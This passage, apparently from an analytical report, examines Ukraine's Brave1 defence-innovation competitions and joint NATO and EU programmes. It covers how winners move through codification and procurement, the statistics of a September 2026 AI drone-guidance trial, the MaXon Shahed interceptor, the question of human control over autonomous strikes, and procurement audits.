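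The schedule has also slipped. In November 2025 the organisers planned to name winners in spring 2026, at a forum for defence innovators, according to UNN's *NATO and Ukraine launch UNITE Brave NATO for defense innovation*. The forum was scheduled for 1 and 2 June in Vilnius, but by April the organisers planned only to open applications in spring and name winners in summer. Applications opened at the end of July.

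InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026) gave 3 August as the deadline for the first stage, five days after the article appeared. Only the Ukrainian partner had to file, and the stage required ownership records, confidentiality statements and letters of guarantee. A pair that had already met through the portal could probably file in time, but a company still looking for a partner had almost no chance.

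No winners appear to have been announced by early December 2026. The organisers had hoped to expand the programme to €50 million after a successful first competition, and NATO still describes that as the plan. The expansion will be hard to justify by the programme's results until some of the pairs have built and tested something.

### BraveTech EU

BraveTech EU, which the European Commission and Ukraine announced in July 2025, has progressed further. In the first of its two phases, teams compete at five-day events called DefTech Forges, where they work on their products with soldiers and engineers and then pitch to a committee. Three teams from each event win €120,000 each and go on to the second phase, field experiments run by the European Defence Agency (EDA).

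The first Forges took place in Estonia and France. European Commission (2026) had scheduled them for June, and the organisers later announced six winners in Kyiv. The descriptions below combine the accounts in the European Defence Agency's *EDA will work with the first group of innovators under BraveTech EU* and Starburst's *BraveTech EU DefTech Forges*:

| Team | Country | Product |
|---|---|---|
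| EdgeX Robotics | Poland | Modular four-wheel-drive ground robot |
| Kova Labs | Finland | Autonomous system for dense forest and low altitude |
| Rannon | Latvia | Rocket-propelled ammunition for drones fighting other drones |
| Smaesh | Germany | Radio network that reroutes messages when links fail |
| Soraccel | France | Drone swarms that operate without satellite navigation |
| Tempterno Defence | Estonia | AI-enabled rocket launcher for use against drones and ground targets |

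Autonomy or AI is central to at least three of these, the Finnish, French and Estonian products. None of the winners is Ukrainian. Brave1 supplies problems from the battlefield and helps find technology, but Ukraine will benefit from these products mainly if its own forces use them.

The EDA planned to test all six in Portugal, alongside its own military experiments, between 28 September and 13 October 2026. The scenarios included reconnaissance with several drones, support tasks for ground vehicles, and keeping a network running while the organisers degraded the connection. The organisers should learn more about a product from these tests than from a pitch. The best four teams then receive €300,000 each and continue in 2027, when two of them win a further €500,000, according to the European Defence Agency's *BraveTech EU*. The names of the four do not seem to be public yet.

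A team that wins at every stage would therefore receive €920,000, including €800,000 after the Forge. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine puts the later funding at up to €750,000, while StartupCafe's *BraveTechEU DefTech Forges ajunge în România* (2026), a sponsored article, puts it at up to €1 million. The EDA's figure is the best one to use because the EDA runs that phase.

Prizes account for only part of the cost. The EDA has €35 million for its phase until the end of 2028 and awards €2.2 million per cycle. Five complete cycles of awards would use less than a third of the money, and much of the rest presumably pays for test ranges, staff and experiments. A separate EU contract for running the Forges and related events has an estimated value of €20 million, according to TED, the EU's procurement journal. Resilience Media (2026) reported up to €50 million from Europe and another €50 million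 from Ukraine for the whole programme.

#### The November 2026 Forges

The organisers scheduled the second pair of Forges for 9 to 13 November 2026 in Germany and Romania. They planned to select 40 teams, 20 for each event, and award grants to six of them. Startups, research groups and individual inventors from the EU, Norway and Ukraine could apply if they had a working prototype. Brave1's experts were to sit on the jury.

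The ministry listed five challenges. Germany and Romania both took autonomous strike drones and modular drones that crews can quickly adapt to a new mission. Germany also took guidance systems, while Romania took ground sensors and drones that resist electronic warfare.

For the electronic-warfare challenge, the Romanian organisers planned to jam the drones under controlled conditions and check whether they could still navigate, communicate and continue the mission. Because every team would face jamming at the same site, the judges could compare products more fairly than from companies' own test reports. The outcome would still depend on how closely the jamming resembled what Russian forces use, and the published outline gives no signal strengths or pass marks.

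The German challenges had the most explicit AI requirements. Bayern Innovativ's *Developing technologies for operational use in Ukraine* describes drones that find and classify objects, coordinate with one another and keep working when communications fail. The operator would set the overall objective, and the drones would carry out as much of the mission as possible themselves. Such drones would do far more than an automatic guidance module and would be much harder to test in five days. The names of the six November winners do not appear to have been published.

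## How do competition results reach the armed forces?

A company that wins a Brave1 competition gets money to finish its product, but nobody is obliged to buy it. The company still has to convince soldiers to try the product, officials to register it, and commanders or procurement staff to order it.

| Step | Who decides | Where a product can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | The company, with Brave1 reviewing progress | The money runs out or the prototype doesn't work |
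| Trials with units | A unit that agrees to try it, or the organisers of a comparative trial | No unit has time for it, or it performs badly |
| Codification | The Ministry of Defence | The documents are incomplete or the tests don't support the claimed performance |
| Recommendation for procurement | The ministry and Brave1, after a trial | No order follows |
| Listing on Brave1 Market | Brave1 | Units prefer products they already know |
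| Order | A unit's commander, or the General Staff and the Defence Procurement Agency | There is no budget, or the product has no combat record |

Companies can take these steps in a different order or skip some. When Brave1 Market opened in 2025, for example, units could buy uncodified products by direct agreement with the maker, according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military* (2025).

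### Codification

Codification depends heavily on tests that the manufacturer runs itself. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples* describes the procedure before a March 2026 reform. The manufacturer wrote a test programme, carried it out and sent the ministry the results, with a description of the product and draft technical specifications. A military representative checked the technical documents, and a commission compared the test results with the performance the manufacturer claimed. If the commission was satisfied, the ministry gave the product a NATO stock code.

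The ministry promises to finish codification within 10 days if the documents are complete, according to its *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. Before that, a small company needs to prepare a full set of design documents, which may take much longer.

A bigger obstacle until March 2026 was that the Ministry of Defence would not codify a product unless a state customer had confirmed a need for it, so a new kind of weapon could be held up because nobody had planned to buy it. The government removed that condition on 2 March, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026). Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications. For drones and battlefield electronic-warfare equipment, the manufacturer's own quality certificate is enough for a purchase, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry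 of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

Codification has sped up. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) reports that it registered more than 1,500 models in the first part of 2026, up from 983 in the same period of 2025. The reform probably helped, although a growing number of manufacturers would also have raised the total. Registration only ever confirmed that a product matched its maker's description, not that it was better than its rivals. The state now checks that description less, so comparative trials matter more than they did.

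### Orders

Units can order products through Brave1 Market with "ePoints", which they earn for verified combat missions such as reconnaissance, evacuating casualties and destroying enemy equipment. The state pays and arranges delivery through a procurement platform, DOT-Chain Defence. In the first year of the updated scheme, which started on 1 August 2025, more than 400 units ordered equipment worth $1 billion and received about 500,000 items, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* (2026).

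The average item therefore cost about $2,000, so ePoints are a realistic route to the armed forces for a maker of small drones or jammers, but hardly for the winner of a missile competition, who needs a state order. The $1 billion also covers products that never entered a competition, and the ministry doesn't publish a separate figure for winners.

Units can also use budget money to buy equipment through the DOT-Chain Defence platform, which offers nearly 800 items from more than 200 manufacturers. The Defence Procurement Agency signs the contracts, and delivery takes nine days on average, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military*. The ministry planned to make 70% of its 2026 drone purchases through the platform (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Lieutenant General Ivan Havryliuk*).

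For central purchases, the General Staff used to request particular drone models. Under an order that Fedorov signed in March 2026, the General Staff instead lists the technical characteristics it needs, and a ranking based on battlefield data determines which drones the state buys. The procurement agency can then split a purchase among several suppliers. It excludes any whose price is at least 30% above the lowest offer and checks that the others can produce the quantity in time, according to *Drones, Billions, and Corruption Risks* (2026) by NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group that monitors defence.

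A ranking like this should help good products whose makers lack connections in the General Staff. It disadvantages new products, which have no battlefield data until somebody uses them. Units can solve that problem by trying a product first. The ministry has also developed a separate mechanism for buying innovations, which the National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP), a state body, announced in April 2026. The production check could still stop a hackathon team that has a working prototype but no factory.

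### The September 2026 guidance trial

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 tested automatic guidance modules from seven companies. It was their first large test of this technology to use the same scenario and pass mark for every company, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

Each company used a multirotor drone larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. The drone had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed, and the organisers recommended their products for procurement.

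Three attempts provide little evidence about any one module. Suppose each attempt hits independently with probability p. A team passes with two hits and a miss, which can happen in three orders, or with three hits. The chance of passing is therefore 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³.

| True chance of a hit | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

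A module that hits half the time is as likely to pass as to fail, and one that hits 70% of the time fails more than one test in five. A company that fails may therefore have a better product than one that passes. Even three hits out of three would not be very strong evidence, because a module with a true hit rate of 37% would do that about one time in 20.

We can learn more from the seven results together. If every module hit half the time, six or more of the seven would pass in only about one trial in 16. The single hit rate that best fits six passes out of seven is about 76%. So the technology as a whole probably works more often than not in these conditions, although a buyer can't tell from the trial which of the six modules that passed is best.

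The attempts were probably not fully independent either. Three flights on the same day at the same kind of vehicle share the weather, light and background, so a module that suits those conditions may hit every time but perform worse elsewhere. The ministry did not give the target's speed or mention jamming, smoke, decoys or other vehicles near the target, all of which a buyer would want to know about before placing a large order.

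The recommendations do not seem to have led to any publicly announced orders by early December 2026, though orders may exist because Ukraine keeps many contracts secret. The six companies also have plenty of competition. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* reports that Brave1 Market offered 46 AI products, including other guidance modules. The ministry said successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but did not give the starting number.

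### MaXon Systems

MaXon Systems is Brave1's best-known example of a company whose technology reached combat quickly. Oleksiy Solntsev founded it in early 2025 to protect cities from Shahed drones with interceptors launched from tethered balloons. By August it had begun combat tests of the system and raised $300,000, according to dev.ua's *A Ukrainian defense tech manufacturer has raised $300,000* (2025). Scroll.media's *Ukrainian Deftech Startup MaXon Secures $350k to Fight Drone Threats* puts the amount at $350,000.

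MaXon then dropped the balloons and built a new fixed-wing interceptor that takes off from the ground. On 8 June 2026 Fedorov announced that a Brave1 participant's interceptor had worked in combat in the Kharkiv region, and that its developer had gone from prototype to combat in less than a year. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* (2026) identified the developer as MaXon. The company had been founded about a year and a half earlier, so "less than a year" makes sense if the count starts with the new design.

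Combat use may have preceded the announcement, because UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* dates Brave1's report of the successful trials to 22 May.

#### What "95% automated" means

The ministry said the technology automates 95% of the interception cycle, from launching the drone to destroying the Shahed (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*). The figure measures how much of the work the system does, not how often interceptions succeed.

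Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026), which draws on an interview with Solntsev, describes how an operator uses the interceptor. The operator presses a button, and the interceptor takes off, climbs to a set altitude and waits. The operator then selects a Shahed on a screen showing radar data and presses Start. The interceptor flies to the target on autopilot, and software from an unnamed Dutch company recognises and follows the Shahed on the final approach. Many Ukrainian developers had already automated the final approach, and MaXon's main advance was to automate the launch and the flight to the target as well.

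The operator can still cancel the attack. Nobody has explained how the ministry arrived at 95%, a figure that depends on how one counts the steps in the procedure.

The test also produced "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with small corrections by pilots. That could mean that most interceptions needed no help or that each one needed a little. The system's success rate is unknown, because the percentage doesn't show how many launches missed and Solntsev said only that there were several confirmed kills.

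The possible benefit is still large. Russia sends Shaheds in groups, but a crew flying by camera can attack only one at a time. An interceptor that needs only a few seconds of attention could let the same crew handle several. It also costs $3,500, while a Shahed costs Russia an estimated $40,000 to $80,000.

The interceptor's main weakness is its speed. It can reach 300 km/h for short periods, which is enough to catch a propeller-driven Shahed flying at about 185 km/h. Jet-powered Shaheds fly at 400 to 500 km/h, according to DroneXL (2026). MaXon says it is working on an upgrade.

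#### Did it win a competition?

There is no public evidence that it did. Brave1 clearly supported the company. UNITED24 Media credits it with helping MaXon close an investment round, and Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026) lists Brave1 among the participants in a February 2026 round. Brave1 normally gives grants, so it may have contributed a grant alongside the investors' money. MaXon also used technology from other companies in the cluster, including balloons and thermal cameras for its first design.

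The 12 winners of the EU-funded call for interceptors and radars have not been named, so MaXon could be one of them. Its current interceptor would be an odd choice, because it reaches 300 km/h and Militarnyi described the call as supporting high-speed interceptors capable of up to 450 km/h. But MaXon might have entered with a faster design or with the detection system it also makes.

MaXon's progress is therefore better evidence for the value of Brave1's contacts, testing and help with investors than for the value of its competitions. It also shows how long the last steps can take. In February MaXon was aiming for first sales in early 2026. In June, although its product had already shot down Shaheds, the company was still going through codification and preparing to fill its first order from a unit. There seems to be no later news of the codification or the order.

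### Detectors for fibre-optic drones, and foreign products

Some trials offer participants only experience and contacts. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research organisation, and the Third Army Corps worked with Brave1 on a two-day "crash test" of systems for detecting FPV drones, especially fibre-optic ones, which emit no radio control signal for ordinary detectors to pick up. The first day was for acoustic systems, which listen for the drone, and the second was for small radars.

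Entrants needed a product at TRL 5 or higher. The organisers gave priority to portable, affordable equipment with a range of 300 metres to several kilometres. Range matters to people on the ground because a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 2 km in 72 seconds.

The companies could compare their results with rivals', talk to frontline brigades and join the institute in developing a complete defence against drones. The call included no prize, no published pass mark and no promise to recommend the best systems for procurement. The feedback could still make taking part worthwhile for a startup that has never tested its detector near the front.

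Foreign companies can test their products through Test in Ukraine, which Brave1 launched in July 2025. According to *Want to Test Your Drone in Combat?* (Litnarovych, 2025), a company can either send its own team to test and adjust the product or hand it to Brave1's specialists, who run the tests and write a report. Brave1 accepts drones, guided missiles, electronic-warfare equipment and AI products. It also offers to help companies find Ukrainian partners for joint production.

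By August 2025, about 45 foreign companies had applied to test weapons in Ukraine, according to DefenseMirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine* (2025). This showed strong interest within weeks of the launch, though applying is much easier than bringing a working product to Ukraine. A good test report might help a company sell to its own government even if Ukraine never orders anything.

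### Does a human decide on each strike?

When the ministry announced the results of the guidance trial, it said that AI makes strikes more effective but that a human still decides whether to carry one out. Whether a human does decide depends partly on what counts as the decision.

If a pilot finds and identifies a vehicle and tells the module to attack, a human has chosen the target. The module then does roughly what many guided missiles do after launch. Few people would say that an artillery shell makes the decision, though its crew can't call it back either.

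The published rules of the trial are less clear than the ministry's statement. Each drone had to "detect and acquire" the vehicle, independently according to LB.ua. If the pilot only sent the drone towards an area and the software picked the vehicle, the human approved an attack without choosing its exact target. The ministry could settle whether this happened by publishing what the pilot did between take-off and letting go of the controls.

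A second objection is that, even when the pilot chooses the target, the situation may change before the drone reaches it. At 100 km/h, a drone needs 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time the vehicle may pass behind a building, a similar vehicle may appear, or civilians may come close. A pilot with a working video link can react, if the system allows it. But these modules are especially useful when jamming cuts the link, and then nobody can cancel the attack. The published pass mark covered only hits and did not require a drone to ignore the wrong vehicle or to break off when told to.

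Hrytseniuk was more open about interceptors in an interview for TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*. He said that Ukraine sometimes keeps a human "in the loop", where the system waits for a person's decision, but mostly "on the loop", where the system continues without waiting and a person can arm it, disarm it or cancel its decisions. He said that interceptors hit Shaheds much more effectively when they don't have to wait.

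The ministry was talking about strikes on ground targets, so his answer doesn't directly contradict it, but it does mean that "a human decides" is not a good description of everything Brave1 supports. MaXon's operator selects the target and presses Start, which is more human control than "on the loop" requires.

The case for autonomy is also much stronger against Shaheds than against vehicles. Shaheds have no crew, and failing to stop one can kill people on the ground. The main danger in intercepting them is hitting a friendly aircraft or dropping debris on a town. A vehicle usually has people in it, and software that can follow it can't necessarily distinguish soldiers from medics or civilians. A level of autonomy that could be reasonable for an interceptor could therefore be reckless for a strike drone near a village.

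### Audits and complaints

Ukrainian drone procurement has drawn extensive criticism, though most of it concerns the system that competition winners must sell to, not Brave1's own choices. In March 2026 the Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state audit body, concluded that more than half of the state contracts for Ukrainian-made unmanned systems broke procurement law. The audit covered 2024 and the first half of 2025. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Problems with drone procurement* (2026), auditors also found inflated costs, late deliveries and uncollected penalties. They put the shortcomings at more than UAH 77 billion, but that figure includes breaches of the rules, so it is not a total of money lost.

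A separate set of classified government audits did estimate losses, at about $1.2 billion across defence procurement in 2024, according to Hromadske's report on a *New York Times* investigation. Eighteen companies received new contracts after defaulting on earlier ones, and six of them had not completed any contract. This is a serious problem for reliable newcomers, because money tied up with a failing supplier can't buy their products.

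NACP (2026) examined how officials decided what to buy and found that they had too much discretion, paid too little attention to battlefield performance and often asked for products by name. According to NAKO, NACP also found that some drones went through trials, while officials accepted other manufacturers' claims without testing them. A company with a better drone could therefore lose to one that had never proved its claims.

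The ministry responded with the March 2026 order on technical characteristics and battlefield data, which NACP said was in line with its recommendations. The September trial also improves on the practice NACP criticised, since all seven companies had to meet the same standard. The audits mostly cover earlier purchases, so they can't show whether the new rules work.

Giving units more choice also creates a risk of corruption. *Corruption in procurement of UAVs and electronic warfare systems*, published by Ukraine's anti-corruption investigation bureau (NABU), describes an alleged scheme in which a member of parliament and a former soldier took up to 30% of a contract's value for influencing a commander to buy FPV drones. Under DOT-Chain Defence, units no longer handle payment, which should make inflated prices harder to hide, but a commander can still favour a particular supplier.

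Manufacturers say they need more revenue to grow. NAKO reported that their associations have long asked the government to reopen arms exports, and that some companies say they will move abroad if it does not. In November 2025 the government agreed to let manufacturers with spare capacity sell to foreign partners. But by the following spring, no Ukrainian drones had reached buyers in the Middle East, and the export control service had suspended permits for the region.

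Some delays come from tax rules rather than from the product or the army's opinion of it. In spring 2026, the return of value-added tax on robotic systems blocked deliveries of ground robots and caused a shortage at the front, according to StateWatch's *DOT's March Procurements* (2026).

The ministry also has an answer to complaints about small orders. Ivan Havryliuk, then first deputy defence minister, said that more than 500 manufacturers were making drones but only some of the models were effective enough (Odessa Journal's *Ivan Havryliuk*). Some companies without orders will have weaker products, but others may have good ones that the army hasn't tested properly. Without published trial results, outsiders will find it very hard to tell them apart.
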